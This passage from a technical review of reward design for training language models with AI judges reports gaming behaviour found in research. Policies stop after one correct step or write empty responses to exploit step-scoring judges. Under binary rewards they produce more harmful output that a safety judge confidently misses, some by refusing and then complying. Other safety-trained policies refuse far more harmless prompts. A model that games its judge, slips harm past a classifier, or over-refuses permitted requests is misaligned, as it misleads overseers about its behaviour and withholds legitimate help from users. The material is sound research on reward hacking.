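A penalty on uncertainty does not help when the judge is confidently wrong, and it can make matters worse. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with rewards from a model that scores each step of a mathematical solution. After about 100 updates, the policy began to write one correct opening step and stop. Asked for the sum of the solutions of $|2n-7| = 3$, it wrote only that the equation leads to the cases $2n-7=3$ and $2n-7=-3$, and received a reward of 0.99.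 The listed examples, from several points in training, received rewards between 0.94 and 0.99.

If such a score is treated as a judge probability, subtracting half the standard deviation can widen an unfinished response's lead over a complete, correct solution. If the unfinished response scores 0.98 and the solution 0.80, the subtraction gives 0.91 and 0.60, so the lead grows from 0.18 to 0.31. The scoring model checks whether steps are correct, and the unfinished response's step is correct, so it gets a high score with little uncertainty even though the response never answers the problem.

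A penalty can also discourage good responses that are unusual. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises a response more the further its internal representation is from those typical of the model before reinforcement learning. This discourages strange exploits, but an original proof or an unconventional story may also be far from typical responses. Disagreement among people causes a similar problem. If three readers in four love a poem and the fourth hates it, an accurate judge's distribution should be wide, and penalising that width would favour a poem that everyone finds fairly good. That may be desirable for medical advice, but it probably isn't for fiction.

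### A judge trained to predict a distribution

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba paper on image generation, starts from subjective ratings. Its judge rates images from 1 to 5 in half-point steps for realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and match to the prompt. The spread of the judge's distribution over ratings helps to train the judge, but the reward is the expected rating, with no bonus or penalty for spread.

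A teacher with 27 billion parameters first learns to write out its reasoning and then give a distribution over ratings. GRPO rewards the teacher when its expected rating is close to the human rating, and when the difference between its ratings of two images with the same prompt matches the difference between the human ratings. A supervised loss also directly raises the probability that the teacher gives to the human rating. A student with 9 billion parameters then learns to reproduce the teacher's distribution without writing any reasoning. This partly avoids the choice between a judge that reasons and one that uses little compute, because the student needs one output token where the reasoning models use about 750.

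On an internal test set, the teacher's expected rating was higher for the image that people preferred in 89.6 per cent of pairs, and the student's in 88.6 per cent. A 9-billion-parameter model that learned to reason and score by the teacher's method, without learning from the teacher, reached 84.0 per cent. Jin and colleagues found that judges learned better when their training reward came from the expected rating instead of the rating they wrote. But all the accuracy measures use the distribution's mean, and most training images have a single human rating, so the results do not establish that the distribution's width matches human disagreement.

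The student then served as the reward for an image generator. An image is a set of continuous values, so the trainer can calculate how a small change to each would affect the expected rating and pass that gradient back to the generator's parameters. In a blind comparison on 400 prompts, annotators preferred the trained generator's images more often than those it made before this training, by 41.3 percentage points. This comparison measures the effect of the whole procedure and does not isolate the benefit of learning a distribution.

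### Dividing the reward among tokens

Text consists of discrete tokens, and the gradient cannot pass through the sampling of a word in the same way. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang and colleagues use it for a more limited purpose, to estimate how much each token contributed to the judge's verdict. The judge sees each token as a vector of numbers, its embedding, and the method works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt. The prompt has a rubric, in which each criterion $c$ has a weight $w$.
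2. For each response and criterion, the judge outputs True or False. A criterion adds its weight to the reward only if the verdict is True.
3. For each True verdict, a backward pass through the judge computes the gradient $g_t$ of the verdict's log-probability with respect to the embedding $e_t$ of each response token. The contribution of token $t$ is $b_t = g_t^\top e_t$.
4. A softmax with temperature $\tau$ turns the contributions into shares $\alpha_t$ that add up to 1. Token $t$ receives $\alpha_t w$, summed over the satisfied criteria and divided by the total positive weight in the rubric.
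5. The return $R_t$ of a token is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. Subtracting the mean return of all tokens in the group and dividing by the standard deviation gives each token its own advantage.

The size of the reward still comes from a hard verdict, so the judge's probability matters only through its gradient.

Suppose a three-token response satisfies the only criterion, its tokens' contributions are 2, 1 and 0, and the temperature is 1. The shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the returns are 1.00, 0.33 and 0.09. If the only other response in the group also has three tokens but fails, the tokens of the successful response get advantages of +2.11, +0.27 and −0.41. Ordinary GRPO would give all three +1. When all the rewards are positive, returns can only fall along the response, so this scheme favours early tokens and can suppress the end of a good answer.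 The softmax also gives every token a positive share, even one that made the verdict less likely.

Zhang and colleagues trained three policies on two medical and two scientific question sets. The judge was a frozen copy of the initial policy, and a separate 30-billion-parameter model graded the test responses. They compared their method with GRPO, using the same rubric rewards, and with RuscaRL, which also uses the rubric to guide what the policy tries. The table gives the scores for the smallest and largest policies.

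| Policy and training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| RuscaRL | 40.7 | 34.3 | 53.9 | 44.1 |
| Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 45.5 | 54.9 | 63.3 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 47.8 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 54.5 |
| RuscaRL | 48.6 | 61.1 | 67.0 | 56.2 |
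| Grad2Reward | 51.1 | 62.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |

Across all three policies, Grad2Reward beat GRPO in all 12 comparisons, by 2.8 points on average, and beat RuscaRL in 10. It also reached GRPO's scores on the two medical collections in a little over half as many training steps. Results were similar with a different grader, and replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with a 30-billion-parameter one raised the HealthBench score only from 44.5 to 45.9.

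Another experiment tested whether the gradient's direction matters by using only its size to divide the reward among tokens. This lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's HealthBench score to 38.0 or 38.7, depending on the measure of size, slightly below GRPO's 39.5. The paper presents even these variants as large improvements over GRPO, but the row labelled GRPO in that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores. Since these variants also favour early tokens, position alone cannot explain the full method's gain on HealthBench. On ResearchQA, however, all the variants scored about 55, so the way of dividing the reward hardly mattered there.

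A token with a large contribution influenced the verdict, but it may still be wrong. The paper's showcase response, advice on preventing malaria, states that chloroquine does not work against *Plasmodium falciparum* and later that it is effective against most strains of malaria. One example from a small model is weak evidence, but rewards for individual tokens should help to remove this kind of flaw.

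### Scoring every step

A process reward model addresses correctness more directly by scoring each step of a solution. Training one usually requires people to label the steps, or reference answers from which to infer the labels. Gadetsky and colleagues replace these with a language model's next-token probabilities. They insert a plus or a minus after each step and read the probabilities $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ that the model gives to the two signs, renormalised to add up to 1. The score for the hypothesis that the first error is at step $j$ is

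$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

If the plus probabilities for three steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.58, and the probability that the solution has no error is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.14.

They score about 13 solutions in one prompt, so that earlier solutions and their proposed labels serve as examples for later ones. This has a side effect, which is that giving every solution the same label can earn a high score, and a correction term discourages it. They then train the process reward model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with added trainable layers, to propose labels with high joint scores. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error, it scored 58.3 on school mathematics and 39.8 on the hardest set. The same language model scoring one solution at a time got 49.8 and 26.6. (The scores combine accuracy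 on correct and incorrect solutions.)

When this model supplied the reward for a policy, the return was approximately the lowest step score. The table gives average percentage accuracy on three mathematical benchmarks, over three runs per setting. For the results in the last column, the trainers added a checker's reward with equal weight for only 10 per cent of the data.

| Policy | Checker only | Step scores only | Step scores and checker |
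|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | 48.6 | 48.2 |

The results for Qwen2.5-7B with step scores come from the last checkpoint before the policy began to submit unfinished solutions, which makes them look better. The checker did not reliably delay this behaviour, perhaps because it covered so few problems. A process reward model trained on human step labels did worse. When it was the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 updates, and policies trained against it ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses, which received a reward of about 0.65.

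Scoring a response by its lowest step score helps explain the one-step responses, because an additional step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a new process reward model by ordinary supervised learning on labels from their unsupervised one. The policy trained against the new model put its entire solution into a single long step.

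## Does rewarding the probability train better than rewarding the verdict?

Sampling a verdict from the judge's probability only adds noise to the reward. Setting the verdict by a threshold also rewards a different kind of policy. In the few experiments that have compared these rewards using the same judge, the probability worked better in safety training and some question answering, but had no advantage in mathematics.

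### Noise from sampled verdicts

Suppose the trainer draws a verdict $V_i$ for response $y_i$ that equals 1 with the judge probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. The mean of $V_i$ is $p_i$ and its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$. If the advantage is simply the reward minus the group's mean, the update is linear in the rewards, and averaging over the possible verdicts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i (V_i-\bar V)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big] = \sum_i (p_i-\bar p)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

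for a given group of responses. On average, then, both rewards move the policy in the same direction.

The two rewards produce different individual updates. If the judge assigns two responses probabilities of 0.72 and 0.60, rewarding the probability always gives the first response 0.12 more. Rewarding a sampled verdict gives the first response more in 29 per cent of draws (0.72 × 0.40), the second more in 17 per cent (0.28 × 0.60), and both the same in the remaining 54 per cent. The average difference is still 0.12, but about one update in six pushes the policy towards the response with the lower probability.

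Rao–Blackwellization replaces a random quantity with its conditional mean. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it reduces the variance of policy-gradient estimates without biasing them, and that its explicit use in training language models is only beginning. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves this kind of variance reduction for a policy-gradient estimate that works on data without checkable answers.

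*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models the judge's score as the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_\xi$. Subtracting the group's mean leaves noise with standard deviation $\sigma_\xi\sqrt{1-1/G}$, where $G$ is the group size. This model can be used to estimate roughly how often a sampled verdict gives a response's advantage the wrong sign. Consider a group of eight responses whose judge probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a response that lies 0.1 above the mean. One sampled verdict adds noise of about 0.45, so the advantage has the wrong sign about 41 per cent of the time. Averaging eight verdicts lowers this to about 25 per cent, and using the probability lowers it to zero. These figures are approximate because verdicts of 0 and 1 are not Gaussian.

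Rewarding the probability helps less when the judge is nearly certain, because sampled verdicts then vary little. The variance of a sampled verdict is 0.01 at a judge probability of 0.99, compared with 0.20 at 0.72. Like averaging votes, using the probability does not correct the judge's systematic errors.

### What a threshold changes

Thresholding the judge's probability at 0.5 involves no random draw, but it changes the training objective from the average probability to the share of responses with a probability above 0.5.

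Suppose a judge gives every response from one policy a 0.51 probability of being correct, and gives responses from another policy 0.95 half the time and 0.45 the other half. Rewarding the verdict, which is 1 if the probability is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, gives the policies average rewards of 1.00 and 0.50. Rewarding the probability gives them 0.51 and 0.70. If the judge is well calibrated, the first policy is right 51 per cent of the time and the second 70 per cent, so rewarding the verdict favours the worse policy.

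A threshold also removes the incentive to improve a response once it passes, which can be an advantage. Two correct solutions with judge probabilities of 0.90 and 0.97 may differ only in fluency. Rewarding the probability would then train the policy to write more fluently, while a threshold would reward both equally. Which reward is better depends on whether small differences in the judge's probability reflect differences in quality.

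### Division by the standard deviation

Rewarding the probability is no longer equivalent to rewarding a sampled verdict when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* identifies this division, not the subtraction of the mean, as the step that changes the objective. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses, the division preserves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Judge probabilities of 0.601 and 0.600 produce the same advantages, +1 and −1, as 0.99 and 0.01.

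Sampled verdicts avoid this exaggeration on average because of the noise that a trainer would like to remove. If two responses have probabilities of 0.601 and 0.600, their verdicts tie 52 per cent of the time and otherwise favour each response almost equally often, so the first response has an average advantage of only 0.001.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains language models to recommend lists of items, examines larger groups. In a group of eight rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.50 unless all eight are equal, so the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51. A fractional reward, such as the share of 40 people who named an item, has no such limit. If one list contains an item that a single person named and the other lists contain none, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 people had named the item.

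One run with the fractional reward diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. A run with another model and a control on length trained normally and matched the binary reward, so the paper calls the amplification a worst case. Its rewards are votes, but the arithmetic is the same for judge probabilities. The trainer can divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch instead, or skip the division, as Agnihotri and Kapoor do. (Dividing by the group's own standard deviation can also cancel the weight of a judge term that a trainer adds to another reward.)

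### Three rewards from one judge

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to pass for a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The stronger model is also the judge, which is given a question and a response and answers 1 if it takes the response for its own and 0 if not. In a pilot with one seed, GRPO raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points when the reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to 1, by 9.0 when it was the probability itself, and by 7.3 when it was a binary verdict.

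Rewarding the probability scored 1.7 points higher than rewarding the verdict, which agrees with the theory, but the difference could easily be chance. In the main experiments, which used the logarithm, the standard deviation between seeds reached 4 points.

Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward changes the objective again. It stretches the differences between low probabilities, so one very poor response dominates the advantages in its group. In the earlier example with judge probabilities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.10, the advantages were +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. With logarithms they become +0.89, +0.59, +0.20 and −1.68, so GRPO reinforces the third response instead of suppressing it.

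The main runs covered four domains with 1,000 training questions each. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy rose by 12.4 points on commonsense questions, 13.0 on GSM8K, 5.4 on programming and 11.9 on database queries. All four rewards in a group were identical in at most 1.1 per cent of groups, compared with 74 to 93 per cent when a checker gave rewards of 0 or 1.

The study also tested whether the extra distinctions reflect differences in program quality. In 259 groups, all four programs failed the test suite but passed different shares of its individual checks. When two programs differed in this way, the one that passed more checks had the higher judge probability in 61.8 per cent of pairs. This is better than chance, but nearly four pairs in ten were still in the wrong order.

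GPT-5 Mini, a second judge, returns only text, so the trainers asked it for ten verdicts on each response and used $\log\frac{m+1}{12}$ as the reward, where $m$ is the number of favourable verdicts. With one seed per domain, accuracy rose by 13.3 points on commonsense questions, 6.9 on programming and 15.6 on database queries. On GSM8K it fell by 22.7 points because the policy drifted into an answer format that the evaluator rejects. Averaged votes can evidently replace the probability, though this takes ten judge calls per response.

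### Training for safety with Jev

Lee and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of a probability with its thresholded version, using the commercial safety judge Jev. They trained two policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. Harmful requests made up 40 per cent of the prompts. The rest were general instructions and borderline requests that resemble harmful ones.

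On the harmful prompts, the reward depended on $p_{\text{harm}}$, the judge's probability of harm. On the others, it was one minus the probability that the response refuses, so the policy could not earn a high reward by refusing everything. The conditions differed as follows:

| Condition | Reward on harmful prompts | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $1-p_{\text{harm}}$ | None |
| Binary | 1 if $p_{\text{harm}}<0.5$, otherwise 0 | None |
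| Delegate | $1-p_{\text{harm}}$ if Jev is confident, otherwise GPT-4o-mini's verdict | None |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini's verdict, 0 or 1 | None |
| Helpfulness | $1-p_{\text{harm}}$ | Helpfulness term on the other prompts |
| WildGuard | $1-p_{\text{harm}}$ from WildGuard, an open safety classifier | WildGuard also supplies the refusal probability |

Each condition had two seeds. Lee and colleagues tested the binary and WildGuard rewards only on Llama. They also ran the probability reward on Llama three more times, with stronger or weaker optimisation.

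They were mainly interested in harmful responses that Jev confidently judges harmless, because a policy could learn to produce more of them without losing reward. Jev's confidence is the larger of $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $1-p_{\text{harm}}$. They set the threshold for a confident verdict at 0.93, the lowest value at which at least 95 per cent of the confident verdicts on 100 labelled responses were correct. Before any training, Jev confidently judged 30 of the 267 harmful responses in a human-labelled test set (11.2 per cent) to be harmless. It never confidently judged a harmless response to be harmful.

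Lee and colleagues tracked these confident misses during training by having two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, label the policy's responses. The labels did not affect the reward. They measured the share of harmful responses that were confident misses, and the amount, defined as confident misses divided by all responses to harmful prompts. If the share rises while the amount falls, training is removing the harm Jev detects faster than the harm it misses. They call a significant rise in the amount "escape", because the policy is then producing more harm that Jev misses.

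In the main probability run on Llama, Qwen3Guard labelled about 103 of every 1,000 responses to harmful prompts as harmful during the first 50 steps, and about 30 in the second half of training. Confident misses rose from 14 to 18 per cent of the responses labelled harmful, but fell from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent of all responses to harmful prompts. With the other seed, this second rate fell from 1.74 to 1.30 per cent. It fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability without a delegate, and significantly in seven.

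Under the binary reward, the amount rose from 2.41 to 3.93 per cent with one seed and from 2.00 to 3.74 per cent with the other. Both increases were significant, which meets the criterion for escape. The total share of harmful responses hardly changed with the first seed (17.1 to 16.5 per cent) but fell from 19.5 to 12.4 per cent with the second.

### Why the binary reward did worse

A response with a harm probability of 0.45 earns the full binary reward, as a refusal does, so the policy has no incentive to replace it with something safer. Binary rewards also tie more often within a group. On Llama, all eight rewards were identical in 92 per cent of harmful-prompt groups under the binary condition and in 70 to 75 per cent under the probability. The probabilities probably tied because Jev returned the same extreme value for every response in a group of refusals. On Qwen, 40 per cent of groups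 tied under the probability and 85 to 86 per cent under GPT-4o-mini's verdicts.

Lee and colleagues add that the binary reward's signal is too large in groups where the rewards differ. Early in training on Llama, the rewards in groups without a complete tie had a standard deviation of about 0.41 under the binary reward and 0.06 under the probability. But their version of GRPO divides by this standard deviation, which removes the difference in size. It multiplies a typical difference between probabilities by about 17 and a typical difference between binary rewards by about 2.4. Amplifying the differences between probabilities this much evidently did not cancel the probability's advantage in these runs.

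The binary condition also shifted the balance between answering and avoiding harm, because on the other prompts it kept the graded reward for not refusing. The policy was therefore often encouraged to answer and only occasionally discouraged from causing harm. This imbalance could explain part of the rise in confident misses, and making the reward for not refusing binary as well would help to test that.

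Other evidence on binary rewards is weaker. When GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were the reward, confidently passed harm rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant. Under Jev's binary reward, the increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts (5.2 and 6.7 points). Lee and colleagues separated out these prompts after seeing the overall results, and gpt-oss's assessments showed no significant change on them.

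The reference judges also overestimate harm. Two people labelled 200 late responses from two of the probability runs on Llama. The final human label was harmful for 13.3 per cent of the 60 responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged. The reference judges' estimates of confident misses were therefore seven to nine times too high. The annotators often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They never both called a confident miss harmful. The audit did not include the binary runs, so nobody has checked how much of the increase in those runs was real harm.

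The WildGuard runs suggest that a probability reward does not prevent escape with every judge. Measured with gpt-oss, confidently passed harm rose from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent with one seed, a significant increase, and from 1.18 to 1.54 per cent with the other. Most of the responses behind this increase began with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. Qwen3Guard labelled few of these responses unsafe, and its labels showed no significant change.

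### Benchmarks and helpfulness

HarmBench measures how often a model complies with 300 harmful requests. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 ordinary instructions with those of a baseline, here the same policy before training, so 50 per cent means no change. The table gives the results for both seeds after 300 steps, in per cent.

| Policy and reward | HarmBench attack success | AlpacaEval win rate |
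|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 28.7 | 50 |
| Probability | 4.0 / 15.3 | 22.7 / 34.1 |
| Binary | 16.3 / 16.7 | 27.5 / 33.9 |
| Delegate | 2.3 / 9.7 | 17.0 / 26.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 / 7.7 | 25.3 / 33.1 |
| Helpfulness | 1.7 / 3.3 | 59.4 / 53.2 |
| WildGuard | 4.0 / 6.3 | 40.3 / 45.2 |
| Qwen, untrained | 24.0 | 50 |
| Probability | 5.3 / 4.7 | 16.8 / 19.7 |
| Delegate | 6.0 / 23.7 | 13.3 / 20.0 |
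| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0 / 19.7 | 17.8 / 25.6 |
| Helpfulness | 2.7 / 11.7 | 44.1 / 46.5 |

On Llama, the probability was far better than the binary reward with the first seed but barely better with the second. The choice of checkpoint matters as much as the seed. In the second probability run, attack success rose from 1.3 per cent after 200 steps to 15.3 per cent after 300. On Qwen, the probability was clearly better than GPT-4o-mini's verdicts at the end, but the two were about level after 200 steps, at 7.0 and 5.0 per cent for the probability and 5.3 and 8.3 per cent for the verdicts. The Qwen comparison also changes the judge as well as the form of the reward. On HarmBench alone, the binary reward would have looked acceptable, since both runs improved on the untrained policy.

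Both forms of the reward made the policies less helpful. On ordinary prompts, the policy only had to avoid refusing, so a short, poor answer could earn as much as a good one. Under the probability reward, Llama's average AlpacaEval answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 and 283, and all 15 checkpoints from the five Llama runs lost to the untrained policy.

To repair this, Lee and colleagues used an expected rating. Jev rates how well a response fulfils the request on five levels from 0 to 4, and the reward on the other prompts becomes

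$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h]}{4} - p_{\text{ref}}$$

where $h$ is the rating and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability of a refusal. An answer with an expected rating of 3 and a refusal probability of 0.05 earns 0.70. With this term, Llama beat its untrained version on AlpacaEval with both seeds, while its attack success fell to 1.7 and 3.3 per cent. Qwen recovered most of its helpfulness but stayed below 50 per cent, and its attack success was higher than under the plain probability with one seed. There was no run with the likeliest rating in place of the expected one, so the gain belongs to the helpfulness term and says little about the distribution.

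The policies also refused more harmless requests in some runs. On OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless prompts that often trigger refusals, Qwen refused 17.9 per cent before training. After training with the probability reward, it refused 47.8 and 76.9 per cent, and with the helpfulness term, 70.2 and 26.6 per cent.

### Sending uncertain cases to another judge

In the delegate condition, GPT-4o-mini judged the responses that Jev was not confident about. It caught 7 of the 9 harmful responses that the human audit had identified among these, but it also flagged 58.1 per cent of the harmless ones. On Llama, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose to 49.7 and 39.3 per cent, compared with 25.6 and 15.7 when the probability alone was the reward, without a clear gain in safety.

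Delegation cannot correct a confident miss because the response never reaches the second judge. Sending every response to the second judge would not have helped much. The audit found 10 confident misses, and when Lee and colleagues later gave them to GPT-4o-mini, it caught none. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, the same response. The sample is small and its labels are disputed, but the results suggest that the judges make similar mistakes.

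### Judging against a reference answer

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* compares binary and soft rewards from a judge that sees a reference answer. The judge receives the question, the last line of the response and the reference, and answers 1 if the response matches and 0 if it does not. The binary reward is a verdict $c$ drawn from its distribution $\pi$. The soft reward is

$$r = \begin{cases}\pi(1) & \text{if } c=1\\ 1-\pi(0) & \text{if } c=0\end{cases}$$

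and zero for any other output. If all the probability lies on the two digits, both lines equal $\pi(1)$ and the draw has no effect. If the judge puts 0.60 on 1, 0.30 on 0 and 0.10 on other tokens, a positive draw earns 0.60 and a negative one 0.70, so the formula slightly favours the wrong verdict. Renormalising the two probabilities would avoid this.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on 30,000 free-form questions in school mathematics or a mixture of university subjects. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger model's verdicts. The researchers tried three policy-gradient methods and standardised rewards over the whole batch, which avoids inflating small differences within a group. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

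| Method and judge | Mathematics, binary | Mathematics, soft | Mixed subjects, binary | Mixed subjects, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, 72B | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE, 7B | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++, 72B | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| REINFORCE++, 7B | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO, 72B | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| RLOO, 7B | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

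In mathematics, the soft reward was slightly worse in five of six comparisons. On the mixed subjects, it was better in four of six, by 1.9 to 3.9 points, and averaged 1.7 points better across all six. The paper suggests that matching mathematical answers is easy, so the judge's probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and the two rewards are nearly equal. In other subjects, the reference answers vary more and the judge is less certain. This fits the noise argument, since a verdict sampled from a near-certain judge is hardly random.

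The gains on mixed subjects may still be partly chance. In a separate experiment with RLOO, the 7-billion-parameter judge and a binary reward, the policy reached 30.8 per cent after training on 20,000 examples. The same combination reached 28.1 per cent with 30,000 examples in the main comparison. The 2.7-point difference is about as large as most of the gains from the soft reward. With 100,000 examples, the binary reward reached 35.0 per cent, more than any soft reward in the table. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the test answers and was also the training judge for half the policies, though its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

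A graded reward can also be much worse than a binary one. The paper compared a binary rule, which checks whether the reference appears in the answer, with a soft version that measures the word overlap between the two. The soft version did worse with all three methods on both sets of questions. With REINFORCE, for example, it led to 41.7 per cent accuracy in mathematics, compared with 57.2 per cent for the binary rule. Extra words lower the overlap even when the answer is correct, so the soft version mostly measured something other than correctness.

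### True or False against ratings from 0 to 10

A trainer can also get finer rewards by asking the judge for a finer verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared True/False verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on medical and scientific questions. The judge writes out each rating, so the ratings are hard verdicts on a longer scale and involve no probabilities. As in *Grad2Reward*, the reward is a weighted sum of verdicts on rubric criteria.

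Two policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, were each trained against two judges, and a separate 120-billion-parameter model graded them on four test sets. Ratings gave the higher average score in 10 of the 16 comparisons: seven of eight with the 20-billion-parameter judge, but only three of eight with the 3-billion-parameter one. Most differences were small. One of the larger ones was on ResearchQA, where ratings raised the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's score from 0.557 to 0.589 with the larger judge.

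If the two formats were equally good and the comparisons independent, ratings would still win at least 10 of 16 about 23 per cent of the time. The comparisons are not independent, because each trained policy was tested on two test sets. Such a margin can also arise easily. In the same study, asking the judge to explain its True/False verdict afterwards, instead of leaving the explanation blank, gave better policies in 12 of 16 comparisons. Text written after the verdict cannot influence it, so the difference must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. In a check with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size, ratings did better on three of four test sets.

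Ratings produced fewer ties between responses than True/False verdicts in all eight training settings, and fewer completely tied groups in seven. But True/False verdicts on a rubric with several criteria already allow many possible totals, and only 2.6 to 8.4 per cent of groups tied completely under them. Reducing ties could therefore help much less than in the Jev experiments, where a single threshold decided the whole reward.

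Overall, the ratings were no more accurate than the verdicts when Zhang and colleagues compared both with the judgments of three stronger models. With the 20-billion-parameter judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings, although the policies trained on them were usually better. The two accuracy measures differ slightly because a rating that is one point off counts as 90 per cent correct. In seven of eight settings, ratings changed less than verdicts when the judge repeated its assessment.

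## How is the judge term combined with the primary reward?

For each response $i$ in a group of $G$, let $c_i$ be the checker's reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let $p_i$ be the judge probability. A trainer can combine the two before GRPO turns rewards into advantages, combine them afterwards, or apply them to different prompts. The choice matters most in groups where every response passes or every response fails. The weight in an ordinary weighted sum has no effect in those groups.

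### Weighted sum

The simplest rule adds the judge probability with a weight $w$:

$$r_i = c_i + w\,p_i$$

Suppose only the first of four responses is correct, but the judge prefers the second.

| Response | Checker | Judge | Total, $w=0.5$ | Advantage | Total, $w=1$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.15 | +1.63 | 1.30 | +1.38 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.90 | +0.53 |
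| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.82 | 0.20 | −0.95 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.82 | 0.20 | −0.95 |

With the checker alone, the second response would have an advantage of −0.58. At a weight of 0.5, its total equals the group's mean of 0.45, so its advantage is zero, and at a weight of 1, GRPO reinforces it.

Any weight below 1 keeps correct responses ahead of wrong ones, because a correct response earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most $w$. But GRPO reinforces whatever lies above the mean. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, a wrong response has a positive advantage when

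$$w\,(p_i-\bar p) > \frac{k}{G}$$

where $\bar p$ is the group's mean judge probability. Hard prompts are therefore the most vulnerable. The second response's judge probability is 0.5 above the mean, and with one correct response in four it takes a weight above 0.5 to reinforce it. With one correct response in eight, a weight above 0.25 would be enough. A weight below $1/(G-1)$, about 0.14 for a group of eight, rules this out in every mixed group and also keeps the advantage of every correct response positive.

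Changing the weight can also have little effect on what the policy learns. In *GDPO*, a paper on training with several rewards, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with a checker and a second rule that gave a reward of 1 for any response of up to 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. They explain that the policy maximises the easier reward first, almost regardless of its weight. A judge that favours fluent writing could cause the same problem, since fluency is probably easier to learn than correctness.

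### When every response fails

If every response fails, $c_i$ is zero throughout and only the judge term remains. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels the weight:

$$A_i=\frac{w\,p_i-w\,\bar p}{\mathrm{std}(w\,p_1,\dots,w\,p_G)}=\frac{w\,(p_i-\bar p)}{w\,\mathrm{std}(p_1,\dots,p_G)}=\frac{p_i-\bar p}{\mathrm{std}(p_1,\dots,p_G)}$$

If a judge assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7 to four wrong responses, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.235, so GRPO computes advantages of −0.85, −0.43, −0.43 and +1.71. These advantages are the same whether the judge term's weight $w$ is 1 or 0.001. At 0.001, the rewards differ by at most 0.0006, yet GRPO reinforces the last response almost as strongly as it would the only correct answer in a group of four (+1.73). Implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator, but this shrinks the advantages noticeably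 only when $w$ times the standard deviation is about as small as $\epsilon$.

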